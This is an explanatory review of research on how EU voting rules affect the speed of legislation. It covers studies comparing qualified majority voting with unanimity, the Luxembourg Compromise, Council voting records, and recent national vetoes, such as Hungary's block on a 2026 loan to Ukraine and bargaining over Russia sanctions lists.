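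Golub returned to the subject in 2007 with 1,669 directives from 1968 to 1998. *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making* (König 2008) summarizes that work and replies to it. Golub had called earlier studies "fundamentally suspect" because they assumed a fixed shape for the hazard rate and ignored effects that change while a proposal is pending. He preferred Cox regression, which leaves the shape open but normally assumes that the ratio between two groups' hazard rates stays constant. That assumption fails if the gap between the voting rules closes after 300 days, so Golub let the effects vary with the logarithm of time. König replies that Golub gave neither a theory nor evidence for this form.

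König also reports that Golub and Steunenberg's reanalysis, published the same year, contradicted several of Golub's findings. In the reanalysis, the delay from Parliament's early legislative role outweighed the benefit of QMV for the first eight months, cancelled it for the next eight, and was smaller than the benefit after 16 months. The estimated Thatcher effect also changed sign, which Golub and Steunenberg explained by a change in her views after a summit in June 1984. König, however, found hardly any change in Britain's party positions that year. This account comes from an opponent in the dispute, but in König's comparison of five studies by Golub, Schulz and himself, all five found that QMV speeds up decisions and Parliament's participation slows them down.

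König also disputes Golub's reason for studying only directives, using a record of whether ministers discussed a proposal or approved it without debate. Ministers discussed about 17% of both regulations and directives between 1984 and 1986. Between 1987 and 1993, they discussed 27% of directives and 16% of regulations, which supports Golub, but between 1995 and 1999 they discussed 10% of directives and 17% of regulations. Some contentious fields, such as fisheries, also have no directives.

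### Adding governments' positions

Decisions that require unanimity may be slower because governments disagree more about the subjects involved, not because of the voting rule itself. König (2007), in *Divergence or convergence*, tried to account for this by adding a measure of disagreement to a study of 9,131 proposals from 1984 to 1998. He used the election manifestos of governing parties to place each government on several policy scales, and measured the distance between the two most extreme governments.

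König concludes that qualified majority voting (QMV) speeds up decisions, that Parliament's participation slows them modestly, and that decisions on agriculture, trade and the internal market take longer when governments are further apart. Adding the distances between governments to the model changed the coefficient for the voting rule by only about 3%, which suggests that this kind of disagreement doesn't explain the effect of QMV. The size of that effect is uncertain, however. In one sentence of the results section, he writes that QMV lengthens the process, which contradicts the abstract, the conclusion and his later summary. This is probably a slip, but it makes the published coefficients hard to interpret.

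Manifestos are also a crude guide to positions on particular laws. König's scale for the internal market counts favourable mentions of human rights and regional autonomy as well as free enterprise. He coded all proposals outside four core areas by the parties' general attitude to European integration. A government that favours integration can still oppose a common tax rate, so the measure is least informative on subjects where governments have kept their vetoes.

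### Separating majority voting from Parliament's role

Treaty reforms that introduced QMV usually also strengthened the European Parliament. Before 1987, Parliament could only give a non-binding opinion, under the consultation procedure. The Single European Act then allowed it to propose amendments that the Council could override only by unanimity. The Maastricht Treaty added co-decision, now called the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament can reject a law. If QMV speeds a proposal up and Parliament slows it down, comparing proposals before and after such a reform shows only the combined effect.

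Estimates of this combined effect differ. Schulz and König's figures imply that a proposal takes about 20% less time under QMV with a formal role for Parliament than under unanimity with consultation. Golub's figures for the years after 1979 imply that a directive takes more than twice as long under the 1987 procedure, which made the same two changes.

The Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in December 2009, allowed a more direct comparison. Häge's *The Efficiency of Legislative Decision-Making in the Council of the EU* used 1,038 legislative proposals from 2005 to 2011 to compare subjects whose rules changed with subjects whose rules stayed the same. It measured the time to the Council's first decision, so that extra rounds of negotiation with Parliament would not automatically lengthen the time measured.

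| Subjects | Median wait before Lisbon | Median wait after Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity replaced by QMV | 580 days | 596 days |
| Unanimity throughout | 362 days | 330 days |
| QMV throughout | 433 days | 449 days |
| Consultation replaced by co-decision | 251 days | 581 days |
| Co-decision throughout | 439 days | 444 days |

Proposals that moved to qualified majority voting (QMV) did not pass faster after the change. But only 31 of the 90 affected proposals came after the treaty, and most had moved to co-decision at the same time. Justice and home affairs, which includes police cooperation, accounted for 71 of the 90. Häge found only ten proposals, four before the treaty and six after, where the voting rule changed and co-decision already applied. The six passed faster than the four, but ten cases are too few to support a conclusion.

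The evidence on Parliament's effect is better, because agriculture already had qualified majority voting when it moved to co-decision, so its voting rule didn't change. The median wait there rose from 223 days to more than 544. Häge suggests that governments bargain harder in the Council when they expect to negotiate with Parliament afterwards, or that public scrutiny makes their delegates less willing to give way.

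Häge also ran a Cox regression on the same proposals, pooling all subjects and years, and estimated a large and significant benefit from QMV. He warns that such an estimate can rest on very few relevant comparisons, because the regression's assumptions fill in the combinations of rules that rarely occur. He therefore recommends reserving judgment on the voting rule and suspects that earlier studies had the same problem. Most other international organizations have no parliament with a veto, so the benefit of QMV on its own is what matters for them, but it is also the hardest effect to isolate in the EU data.

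### Studies of more recent legislation

Kaveshnikov and Domanov (2022), in *Factors behind legislative duration in the European Union*, applied Cox regression to 1,124 directives that the EU adopted between 1990 and 2019. They found that after 2004 the voting rule had no effect on how long a directive took. Stronger parliamentary involvement, new subject matter and greater complexity all slowed adoption, while a 2007 agreement that consolidated the informal three-way talks between the institutions sped it up.

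They also found that only the 1995 enlargement slowed the legislative process, although only three countries joined that year, compared with ten in 2004. Golub had found no delay from the accession of Greece, Spain and Portugal in the 1980s. These results don't fit the decline that the coin-toss models predict. Golub suggests that because countries have to accept existing EU law before they join, new members may add less disagreement than their number suggests.

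Three years later, the same researchers, Kaveshnikov and Domanov (2025), studied what the Council did rather than what the treaty allowed. *The Impact of Renunciation of Consensus* covers 2,546 directives and regulations adopted between 1994 and 2019. They found that departing from consensus sped up adoption, but by less than Parliament's growing powers slowed it. They concluded that the EU has nearly exhausted the possible gains from abandoning consensus.

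This estimate may be too low. Ministers probably vote without consensus mainly on contentious texts, which would take longer under any procedure. Part of the benefit of QMV may also come from proposals on which a reluctant government gives way because it could be outvoted, but the 2025 study counts these as consensus.

*In the shadow of the European Council*, by Bressanelli, Koop and Reh, covers 2,139 files under the ordinary legislative procedure between 1999 and 2024, including those still pending. Adopted files took 639 days on average. The main models do not include the voting rule, but the results show how much speed can vary within a single procedure. At any given point, pending proposals that responded to a crisis, such as the pandemic or Russia's invasion of Ukraine, had a 78% higher rate of adoption than otherwise similar proposals. A package of laws on the eurozone debt crisis took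 405 days.

Political pressure on its own had a less consistent effect. A recent proposal tended to pass faster when national leaders named it as a priority at a summit, but this benefit began to fade after about 18 months and had disappeared by about 30. Bressanelli and colleagues left out 260 files that the Commission withdrew or the legislators rejected. When they instead counted these as pending until the end, the results were very similar.

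### Sample, period and model

The studies differ in several ways at once, so no single difference explains the range of results.

| Study | Laws | Pending proposals | Effect of the voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloot and Verschuren | five years, 1975–86 | left out | none |
| Schulz and König | all binding laws, 1984–94 | included | unanimity takes 4.8 times as long |
| Golub (1999) | directives, 1974–95 | included | QMV takes 74% less time to 1979, then 13% less |
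| König (2007) | all binding laws, 1984–98 | included | QMV is faster |
| Häge | legislative proposals, 2005–11 | included | no visible gain from QMV after Lisbon |
| Kaveshnikov and Domanov (2022) | directives, 1990–2019 | left out | none after 2004 |

The omission of pending proposals could explain why Sloot and Verschuren found no effect. It could also bias the 2022 result, since its data exclude directives on which the Council remained deadlocked. But Kaveshnikov and Domanov report that the effect disappeared after 2004, and their data for earlier years have the same omission. The omission could explain the change only if deadlocked proposals under unanimity became more common after 2004.

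The type of law probably matters more. Schulz and König's data overlap with Golub's for 1984 to 1994, yet one analysis shows unanimity taking almost five times as long and the other shows a difference of 13%. More than two thirds of the proposals in Schulz and König's data concern agriculture and trade, and most regulations and decisions make specific adjustments to existing law. Their model adjusts for subject and type of law, but it assumes that unanimity multiplies the wait by the same factor for every subject and type. If QMV greatly speeds up routine adjustments but does little for broad directives, a single average would be inaccurate for both.

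Researchers also count proposals differently. König's later dataset has 6,333 proposals up to October 1993, while the earlier one has 5,183 up to the end of 1994, although both come from the same EU database. QMV applies to 66% of proposals in the later dataset and 80% in the earlier one. Some of the difference reflects the later years, but researchers also have to decide how to treat proposals that have several legal bases or that the institutions merge or split.

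The choice of statistical distribution affects the estimated advantage of qualified majority voting less than the choice of method does. Golub's three models put the advantage in the 1970s at 74%, 66% and 65%. Häge's results show a larger difference between regressions that pool all subjects and comparisons of the same subjects before and after a reform.

The narrowing gap between QMV and unanimity after 2004 may partly reflect changes in which subjects each rule covers. Before Lisbon, the subjects that were about to move to QMV had a median wait of 580 days, compared with 362 days for subjects that stayed under unanimity and 433 for those already under QMV. Moving such slow subjects from unanimity to QMV lengthens waits under QMV and shortens them under unanimity, even if no proposal becomes faster or slower. Border controls moved to co-decision shortly after 2004, and police cooperation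 followed in 2009.

### Which subjects stay under unanimity

Governments keep their vetoes mainly where they fear being outvoted, so unanimity tends to apply to the subjects on which agreement is hardest. Suppose routine proposals take 100 days and sensitive ones 500 under either rule. If four fifths of the proposals under QMV are routine, the average there is 180 days. If only one fifth of those under unanimity are routine, the average is 420. Unanimity then appears to more than double the wait, although the voting rule has no effect in this example.

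Schulz and König reduce this problem by comparing proposals within broad policy areas, but they don't remove it, because the voting rule can differ within an area. For example, if product standards and taxes are both classed as internal market laws, the estimated effect of the voting rule would include the difficulty of agreeing on taxes.

Golub considered adding the importance of each proposal to his model but decided that he couldn't measure it objectively. He asks, for example, whether adding a chemical to a list of controlled substances matters more than setting safety standards for toys. The length of a text isn't a reliable measure either, since some short directives set the framework for a whole field. He also addressed the objection that only trivial matters fell under QMV before 1987. An earlier team that ranked EU legislation from 1958 to 1981 had found many "very important" and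 "fundamental" proposals, and no general decline in the number of fundamental ones. That ranking makes triviality a less likely explanation for his results, but it doesn't show that proposals under the two rules were equally difficult.

Selection also works in the opposite direction. The Commission may weaken or never propose texts that it expects to fail under unanimity, so the proposals recorded under unanimity are easier to pass than the ones it would have made under QMV. The measured wait therefore understates how much the veto obstructs legislation. Survival models cannot correct for the missing proposals because they are not in the data.

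## Formal voting rules and consensus habits in the EU Council

The duration studies sort proposals by the voting rule in the treaty, but EU governments seldom outvote each other, even when the rule allows it. *All Roads Lead Away from Rome* (Kleine 2008) describes a Council whose members almost never vote and look for unanimous agreement even where a majority would be enough. If every government can hold out as long as it likes, qualified majority voting (QMV) works like unanimity, and there must be some other reason why QMV proposals pass faster, such as easier subjects.

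Alternatively, the threat of a vote may change behaviour even if nobody calls one. Political scientists call this the shadow of the vote. A minister who knows that the others could adopt a text without her has a reason to settle for a small concession while they still want her support.

### The Luxembourg Compromise

The 1957 Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community, set different voting rules for different subjects. QMV applied immediately in a few fields and was due to replace unanimity in others in January 1962 or January 1966. In June 1965, French president Charles de Gaulle began a boycott of Council meetings, officially over how to pay for the common farm policy. According to Golub and Ovádek's *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making* (2024), his main concern was arguably the wider use of QMV from 1966.

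The boycott ended in January 1966 with the Luxembourg Compromise, whose text appears in Hansard (1974), the official record of the British Parliament. The six governments agreed that when a majority could decide an issue but a member's "very important interests" were at stake, they would try to find a solution acceptable to all "within a reasonable time". The French delegation added that in such cases "the discussion must be continued until unanimous agreement is reached". All six governments noted that they disagreed about what should happen if they failed to reach agreement, but that work could resume anyway.

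The text therefore gives no government a veto. It records that France claimed one and that the six did not agree on the point.

In the standard account, governments went much further than the text of the compromise. According to CVCE, they made unanimity the normal procedure and sometimes used the compromise to block decisions on minor issues. Hansard's *Luxembourg Agreement* fits this account. It records the British minister Roy Hattersley telling Parliament that Britain had never needed to define its very important interests, because the Council normally decided by unanimous consensus. Anthony Teasdale, a historian of the period, estimates that governments formally invoked the compromise only about ten times in 15 years, but that the habit of unanimity it created stopped hundreds of Commission proposals.

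### The Paris communiqué

By 1974 many governments thought the habit of seeking unanimity had gone too far. According to a French foreign ministry note written shortly before that December's summit in Paris, all delegations were ready to give up "abusive" use of the Luxembourg compromise, but they had trouble agreeing on the wording. Britain wanted a reference to the compromise or to vital interests, and Germany rejected both. The final communiqué, reproduced by CVCE, calls on governments to stop making agreement on all questions depend on unanimous consent, whatever their positions on the compromise.

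Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, told Parliament days later that the summit had agreed to no change in the practice. He had reason to play down the summit's outcome, since his party was divided over Europe and a referendum on membership was coming. In February 1975 Hattersley repeated that each government would decide for itself which matters involved important national interests (Hansard, 1975).

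Most historians and political scientists conclude that Paris changed nothing and that majority voting stayed inoperative until the treaty reform of the mid-1980s. They rely largely on officials' recollections of how often the Council voted, and these conflict. One former ambassador counted between six and ten majority decisions from 1966 to 1974 and about 35 from 1974 to 1979. A former head of the Council's legal service remembered a few votes a year, rising to about ten in 1980. The Commission reported that majority voting had become standard practice by 1977.

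Golub and Ovádek object that even an accurate count of majority votes would not measure the influence of majority voting. They compare these votes to nuclear weapons, whose deterrent effect nobody would measure by the number of detonations. A threat that always works never has to be carried out, so the threat of a majority vote could be at its strongest in a year when none takes place.

### Testing the standard account

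Golub and Ovádek instead measured how fast proposals passed. They took the 1,616 proposals that the Commission made directly under treaty articles between 1973 and 1976, which excludes much routine business. Of these, 785 came before the Paris communiqué and 831 after it. They followed each proposal until the start of 1981 and used survival analysis to compare hazard rates under the two rules.

On the standard account, the Luxembourg Compromise disabled QMV and the 1974 Paris summit failed to restore it. If so, proposals under QMV should have passed no faster than those under unanimity, either before or after the summit. If Paris did restore QMV, proposals under it should have begun to pass faster than those under unanimity after 1974.

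Proposals under QMV passed faster in both periods, and the summit did not significantly change the gap. In the model that pools all types of law, QMV raised the hazard rate by nearly 30% after three weeks, 70% after three months and 125% after a year. If 10% of the proposals pending under unanimity pass in a given month, a 125% increase means about 21% pass under QMV.

Golub and Ovádek also ran a separate model for each type of law. Their published figures for QMV after Paris match their coefficients only if the baseline is unanimity before Paris. The last column uses the same coefficients to compare QMV with unanimity after Paris.

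| Type of law | Proposals in model | QMV effect before Paris | After Paris, as published | After Paris, same-period comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directives | 196 | +400% | +230% | +115% |
| Regulations | 963 | +43% | +25% | +36% |
| Decisions | 389 | +58% | not given | +33% |

The figure for directives is very imprecise. Only about 20% of directives, roughly 40 proposals, fell under QMV, and the standard error is consistent with an increase of anywhere from about 100% to 1,100%. The apparent fall after Paris, which is the opposite of what the summit intended, is significant only at the 10% level, as is the estimate for decisions. The estimate for regulations is smaller but better supported.

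In these separate models the effect of QMV stays constant over time, but it grows in the pooled model. Directives may explain the difference, because they take longest to pass and so make up a rising share of the proposals still pending, and QMV has its largest estimated effect on them. Schulz and König, who studied the following decade, found the reverse pattern, with the two rules converging after about 300 days.

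About 70% of the proposals fell under QMV, which also contradicts one explanation for the summit's failure, the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik's suggestion that nearly all decisions in the 1970s were formally subject to unanimity. Golub and Ovádek had expected the Commission to use the communiqué to propose more laws under QMV, but the QMV share fell slightly for all three types.

### What the speed comparison leaves open

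Golub and Ovádek conclude that QMV always worked, so the summit had nothing to restore. But, as in the studies of later periods, the subjects under QMV may have been easier to agree on. That would also explain their result, because those proposals would have passed faster both before and after the summit even if every government had a veto in practice.

A change caused by the Paris communiqué could have ruled this out, because the informal rule changed while the subjects of the proposals stayed the same. No such change occurred, so the evidence for QMV comes from comparing different proposals, as in most of the duration studies. The main models adjust for the type of law and for whether the Council had to consult the European Parliament. The results hold when Golub and Ovádek add measures of how far governments differed on the left–right scale and on European integration, but neither measure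 shows how hard it was to agree on a particular proposal.

Two other pieces of evidence favour their reading. The Commission's analysis for the summit listed only five QMV proposals that governments were improperly blocking with veto threats, far fewer than Teasdale's hundreds, although such a list leaves out proposals that the Commission had withdrawn, weakened or never made. Golub and Ovádek also cite Ovádek's finding that adoption rates fell during the six-month boycott but showed no obvious lasting change afterwards. That matters because their own data begin in 1973 and cannot show how the Council worked before the Luxembourg Compromise.

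Governments at the time nevertheless believed that the veto was being abused, and the Commission agreed. Golub and Ovádek acknowledge that their results do not match these perceptions and do not claim to explain why. Ministers may have remembered a few painful blockages better than the many proposals that passed without trouble.

### The agricultural tariff cases

The evidence that fits their argument least well comes from their own archival work. Two treaty articles could plausibly cover temporary cuts in import duties on farm products. Article 43, on farm policy, required QMV, while Article 28, on customs duties, almost always required unanimity. The Commission preferred to use Article 43, while the Council preferred Article 28.

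In April 1975 the Commission proposed lower duties on 31 products, including herring and Christmas trees, under Article 43. Ireland opposed the cuts on several kinds of fish, and Italy opposed those on beans and bitter oranges. A month later a senior Commission official, Klaus Meyer, wrote that Ireland stood alone against the others and that the "prospect of a vote" had speeded up agreement. He thought the Paris communiqué would help the Commission keep Article 43.

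Golub and Ovádek followed the file to its end and found a more mixed outcome than the memo suggests, though the memo alone is good evidence for the shadow of the vote. Ireland gave way on fresh salmon, salted salmon and crawfish tails. It held out on mackerel and herring and got higher duties than the Commission had proposed, 15% instead of 12% on mackerel and 12% instead of 8% on herring. The Commission also dropped oranges, as Italy wanted, and canned salmon, probably for Ireland. The Council then adopted the regulation under Article 28. The Netherlands, which had supported Article 43, accepted the change to get a quick agreement.

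This was the usual outcome. Golub and Ovádek examined 28 such tariff proposals from 1973 to 1976. According to their list of cases, the Commission based 21 of them on Article 43, and the Council moved 19 of those to Article 28. The summit did not change this, since the Council moved ten of the 11 proposals made before it and nine of the ten made after it. Nor did proposals made under Article 43 pass faster, waiting an average of 93 days before the summit and 100 days after it.

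These cases show that a majority rule in the treaty did not guarantee that the Council would use it. They also complicate the speed comparison, which classifies each proposal by the article the Commission chose. All 19 count as QMV proposals, although the Council adopted them under unanimity. They make up only about 1% of the sample, and Golub and Ovádek chose tariffs because two articles were available. The bias would be serious only if the Council often changed the article on other subjects too.

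But the switches are also hard to reconcile with the standard account. If the Luxembourg Compromise had already given every government a veto, the Council would have had little reason to insist on Article 28 in 19 cases. Governments that avoided QMV presumably thought it could hurt them. They may also have had other motives. Article 43 required the Council to consult Parliament, and repeatedly accepting Article 43 would have strengthened the Commission's claim to the whole field.

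### How often governments contest a decision today

The Council now publishes its votes on legislation, so counts no longer depend on officials' memories. The main source is its register, *Results of public votes*, which records how each government voted. *The State of Consensus in the EU* (von Ondarza and Stürzer, 2024), written for the German research institute SWP, uses the register to analyse more than 1,300 votes from December 2009 to September 2023. No government voted against in 83% of the votes that could have been decided by majority.

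That figure includes votes in which some governments abstained. Every government voted in favour in only 64% of cases. Two theses that count abstentions as dissent found nearly the same level. The doctoral thesis *Essays on legislative decision-making in the European Union* (Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi, 2025) covers laws under both voting rules, while the master's thesis *The 'Culture of Consensus' under Strain* (László, 2025) covers only QMV.

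| Source | Period | Decisions | At least one vote against or abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Ondarza and Stürzer | 2009–2023 | over 1,300 | 36% |
| Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi | 2010–2021 | 1,154 | 34% |
| László | 2015–2023 | 784 | 35% |

Contesting a third of decisions is a lot for a body known for its consensus, but most contested decisions have very few opponents. In Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi's data, 56% had a single dissenter and only 9% had five or more. About 2.5% of all government votes were noes or abstentions.

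How often governments contest decisions varies widely by subject, type of law and country. Governments contested 66% of decisions on social policy and 16% of those on finance, and 44% of directives compared with 31% of regulations. Britain voted no or abstained in 12.8% of its votes, Hungary in 5.5% and France in 0.3%.

The trend is less clear. László cites 16% of decisions as contested before the Lisbon Treaty, less than half the present level, but found no steady increase between 2015 and 2023. EUmatrix's *EU Council consensus now below pre-Brexit levels* reports that the share of unanimous decisions fell from over 70% in 2020–2022 to below 60% by early 2025. EUmatrix, a consultancy that sells analysis of Council politics, has not published a detailed method with these figures. Its update, *EU Council* (2026), again finds fewer unanimous decisions and names Hungary as the main outlier.

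All of these counts have the same gaps. Bochtler, Majewski and colleagues point out in *Documentation European Union Council Monitor* that the published votes are mostly on final compromises. Votes on the Council's negotiating position usually remain unpublished, as do those on sanctions. László adds that proposals that fail to win a sufficient majority never enter the register, though such failures are probably rare, because the government chairing the Council avoids calling a vote it expects to lose. The register therefore also cannot show how many proposals were dropped before a vote.

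### Why a unanimous vote is ambiguous

A high share of unanimous votes could reflect a strong threat of being outvoted, a real habit of consensus, or both. Suppose nine governments are negotiating over a 20% import duty. Eight want to abolish it, one wants to keep it, and seven votes are enough to decide.

If the eight are willing to outvote the ninth, it will probably accept a duty of 2% in exchange for its vote, since it would otherwise get nothing. If the eight believe they must satisfy everyone, the ninth can refuse until they offer 15%. The recorded vote is nine to zero in both cases, but the second law sets a much higher duty and probably took much longer to negotiate.

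A government that expects to lose may also vote yes without winning any concession, because a no vote would not change the outcome and might annoy its partners. Another may vote no to please its voters after getting most of what it wanted. A rise in contested votes is therefore equally hard to interpret. It could mean that majorities have become more willing to override objections, or only that ministers find it more useful to show their voters that they objected.

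France's record is similarly hard to interpret. It dissented in three of 1,154 decisions, and it may have agreed with nearly everything, had enough power to get texts changed early, or preferred not to record its dissent when it lost.

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to look at something other than the final vote:

- **Time.** Under a true habit of consensus, equally difficult proposals should take equally long under either rule. Golub and Ovádek's results point to an effect of QMV, but they cannot establish that the proposals were equally difficult. A more direct measure would be how long ministers go on negotiating after a sufficient majority already exists.
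- **Content.** Comparing the final law with each government's opening position shows how much an isolated government gained. In the 1975 tariff case, Ireland got more than a state facing certain defeat would expect, but less than one with a secure veto.
- **The size of the minority.** Under a consensus habit, one objection should be enough to stop a text. Under the shadow of the vote, others need to worry only about a group large enough to block.

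The present Council only partly passes the last of these tests. It adopted 220 of the 1,154 decisions Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi studied despite a no vote or abstention from a single government. It is unknown whether any of these issues was important enough for the government concerned to demand a veto. Larger groups seldom lose, even when they are too small to block. Von Ondarza and Stürzer found no vote in which Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia were all in the minority, although together they have far less than the 35% of the EU's population needed to block a proposal. They infer that ministers keep negotiating when all four object. The voting rule alone would not produce this restraint, because it allows up to 12 states to be outvoted.

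The consensus habit may also depend on the voting rule. In 1966 only France insisted that talks must continue until everyone agreed. By 1983 five of the ten member states held this view, according to a parliamentary answer (Hansard 1983). If enough governments refuse to vote while a partner claims a vital interest, the proposal cannot get a qualified majority, so a minority of states can protect an informal veto. The veto holds only if those governments are willing to refuse. The same answer gives one exception to the practice, when the Council adopted farm price decisions over Britain's objections on 18 May 1982.

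### Asylum policy

EU governments gave up their vetoes on asylum, and some now want them back. Hungary believes the majority decisions of 2015 and 2016 on relocating refugees violated its sovereignty. When the Council later adopted by majority its position on reforming the asylum system, Hungary and Poland repeatedly tried to move the subject to the European Council, where heads of government decide by unanimity. The other members refused. The two countries then blocked joint conclusions on migration there for several months, and the European Council's president issued some of them in his own name.

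Like the Council's insistence on Article 28 in the 1970s, this dispute shows that governments expect the formal rule to matter. A government that could rely on consensus in the Council would gain little by moving a subject to a body that decides by unanimity. The dispute also shows the limits of QMV, since the losing side took its objections to another body where it still had a veto.

There is much less evidence on how the switch to QMV affected asylum law as a whole. Von Ondarza and Stürzer report that the share of justice and home affairs votes in which no government voted against fell from 80% before Brexit to 70% after it. Asylum was already subject to QMV throughout that period, so the switch cannot have caused the fall. The closest study to a before-and-after comparison is Häge's, on the Lisbon Treaty. Most of the proposals in it that moved to QMV concerned home affairs, but it could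 not separate the effect of QMV from that of Parliament's new veto.

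## Recorded vetoes and blocked agendas

The Council's register of votes leaves out proposals that a single government stopped. Ovádek's *Tracking EU Member States’ Vetoes* collects every publicly reported veto since 24 June 2011. It counts a veto whenever a member state blocks common EU action, even temporarily, by opposing a measure that needs unanimity.

He counts repeated vetoes on the same issue separately. For example, when Hungary and Slovakia both blocked sanctions on Georgian officials in December 2024, he counted two vetoes. The tracker therefore lists more vetoes than blocked issues, with 44 vetoes by 15 states on 36 issues in January 2026.

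*The unanimity trap* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas) gives a later total from Ovádek of 48 vetoes by March 2026, or just over three a year. Hungary cast 21 of them, Poland seven, and Greece, the Netherlands and Austria two each. *Is the EU done with member states using vetoes* (Kiorri and Yilmaz) says that Hungary's 21 vetoes covered 38 issues. This can't be right, since each veto concerns one issue, and 38 is probably the number of issues vetoed by all member states combined.

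Many of the vetoes concern foreign policy, including sanctions, aid to Ukraine and joint statements. Several others blocked steps in EU accession talks, and a few concern internal subjects such as tax. Their importance varies widely. The Czech Republic's refusal in October 2024 to back a statement urging a ceasefire in Lebanon counts the same as a refusal to harmonise minimum corporate tax.

Hungary's vetoes became much more frequent in late 2023. In March 2025, Ovádek counted 18 since 2011, nine of them since October 2023, so the rate rose from about one every 16 months to one every two months. Going by the later total of 21, Hungary cast three more in the following year.

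Ovádek mentions polarization as a possible reason reported vetoes have become more common. He also points to the Lisbon Treaty, which created the office of the High Representative and so gave governments more joint statements to block. But that office already existed when his data begin, so it cannot explain a jump in 2023. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 probably matters more, because it led to a long series of decisions on sanctions, aid and accession that all required unanimity. Governments and journalists may also have become more likely to publicize vetoes.

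### The €90 billion loan to Ukraine

In December 2025, EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion, about two thirds of what it needed for the next two years. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic agreed on condition that they did not take part in the borrowing. The European Parliament passed the three necessary laws on 11 February 2026. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Revealed* (2026), two of them needed only a qualified majority in the Council. The third, which changed the EU's long-term budget so that it could guarantee the loan, required unanimity. Hungary's ambassador objected to it on 20 February. The unanimity requirement for this one law meant that Hungary could stop a loan it wasn't helping to fund.

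Hungary said it would block a €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine "as long as Ukraine blocks the Druzhba pipeline", which carries Russian oil to Hungary through Ukraine (Sinico 2026, *Hungary threatens veto of €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine*). Deliveries had stopped in January. Ukraine blamed damage from Russian drones, while Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, accused Ukraine of delaying the repairs. According to the Ukrainian news site Babel, Politico reported that Hungary also demanded a €16 billion EU loan for itself.

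Orbán lost an election on 12 April. Ten days later, Ukraine began pumping oil again and the EU's ambassadors reached a deal (The Irish Times, *EU provisionally approves €90bn loan to Ukraine and new Moscow sanctions*, 2026). The Council gave final approval on 23 April, 62 days after the ambassador's objection. A package of sanctions on Russia, planned for February, passed the same day (Global News, *Ukraine gets US$106B loan package from EU after Hungary changes vote*).

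The delay used up most of Ukraine's safety margin. Economists had expected it to run short of money by June, and after the deal the EU expected to make the first payment in late May or early June.

It is less clear that the veto got Hungary its oil. Ukraine said it was repairing the pipeline as fast as it could, and if that was true, deliveries would have resumed without the veto. Orbán's defeat may also have made a settlement easier, since his successor, Péter Magyar, had already promised to stop blocking the money.

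The case also shows how much a count of vetoes depends on the source. EPRS's *EU support for Ukraine for 2026–2027* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, names only Hungary as blocking the budget change. An earlier version names both Hungary and Slovakia. Heinz and Batista Cabanas also describe Hungary as vetoing the loan at a March summit. Under Ovádek's definition, this dispute could count as one, two or more vetoes.

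### Vetoes after Hungary's change of government

Magyar took office on 9 May 2026. Babel reported that his foreign minister, Anita Orbán, told parliament that Hungary had used the veto for "political theatre" rather than as a last resort. In June Hungary stopped blocking €6.6 billion of defence aid to Ukraine (Zavadska, 2026, *Budapest Lifts Block on Ukraine Aid*). It also ended a 17-month veto on Ukraine's accession talks.

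The EU divides these talks into six clusters of subjects, and every member must agree to open each one. It opened the first on 15 June. Pitsuriak reports in Babel that Hungary then blocked a step needed to open more, and that the new government insisted on removing the words "as soon as possible" about Ukraine's membership. The EU opened a second cluster in July, but Hungary held up the others. According to UNN's *Hungary lifts veto on advancing Ukraine’s EU accession* (2026), Hungary wanted Ukraine to pass a law on the educational rights of national minorities, including ethnic Hungarians.

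The two governments reached an agreement, and the EU opened two more clusters on 13 October, according to Euronews' *EU opens two more Ukraine accession clusters as Hungary lifts veto* (2026). Hungary held up the last two clusters until 18 November without giving a reason. EU diplomats quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Hungary lifts block on further progress for Ukraine, Moldova EU membership bids* thought the new government did not want to look soft on Ukraine. Opening the clusters is an early step in a process where a member can veto progress at more than 100 points, according to UNIAN's *Hungary Is Ready to Lift Its Veto on Ukraine's EU Accession*.

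Magyar's demand concerned minority rights, which are relevant to whether a country should join the EU, whereas Orbán's concerned an oil pipeline, which has little to do with a loan. But Kiorri and Yilmaz point out that the EU has no formal way to distinguish a veto that protects a vital interest from one used to extract an unrelated concession.

### Bargaining over the sanctions list

Other governments have used unanimity to win concessions. Népszava's *Elkezdett ragadni az orbáni példa*, which summarizes a Financial Times analysis, describes how Greece held up a package of sanctions on Russia in the summer of 2026. Greece wanted to protect its shipping companies from a ban on carrying Russian liquefied gas to other countries, and obtained an exemption for some contracts signed before the war.

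France obtained a concession in September over the EU's travel bans and asset freezes on almost 3,000 people and companies. These sanctions, imposed over the war in Ukraine, expire unless all members renew them, usually every six months. At the previous renewal, in March, Slovakia wanted to remove the billionaire Alisher Usmanov from the list but gave way, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart. In September, France also sought his removal. The other 25 governments did not agree to remove him, but they could not renew the list without France and Slovakia. The Straits Times' *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal* reports that the ambassadors extended the list by a week.

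That week Luxembourg asked for the removal of a second businessman, Mikhail Fridman, who was suing the country for billions over his frozen assets. Latvia opposed both removals and briefly held up the deal. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU in showdown over Russian oligarch sanctions as deadline nears* describes the proposed compromise as removing both men in exchange for a three-year renewal. According to Népszava, the governments agreed to this. The day after Usmanov's removal, Azerbaijan pardoned a French citizen it had jailed for espionage. France cited national security and did not confirm a deal.

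Latvia had the same veto as France but couldn't use it to get its way. Blocking the deal could have let the sanctions expire, which was worse for Latvia than removing two names. In a dispute over renewal, a veto is most useful to the member that minds the expiry least, or can persuade the others that it does. This is a version of the holdout problem in the laboratory experiments, which also required every member's consent.

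Eleven EU governments wrote to the High Representative in September calling for an end to obstructive vetoes in foreign policy. Gândul's *11 țări ale Uniunii Europene, printre care și România, solicită schimbarea politicii* lists France and Luxembourg among the signatories. The governments propose using a treaty clause that lets the Council decide some foreign policy questions by qualified majority, but activating that clause requires unanimity.

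### What the tracker misses

Ovádek says his count is too low, partly because it relies on public reports and so leaves out any veto that governments kept to themselves. Heinz and Batista Cabanas quote the political scientist Thu Nguyen, who notes that governments often use vetoes near elections to show voters that they are defending national interests. Such vetoes are very likely to be reported, whereas a government that blocks a measure its own voters want has an incentive to keep its veto quiet.

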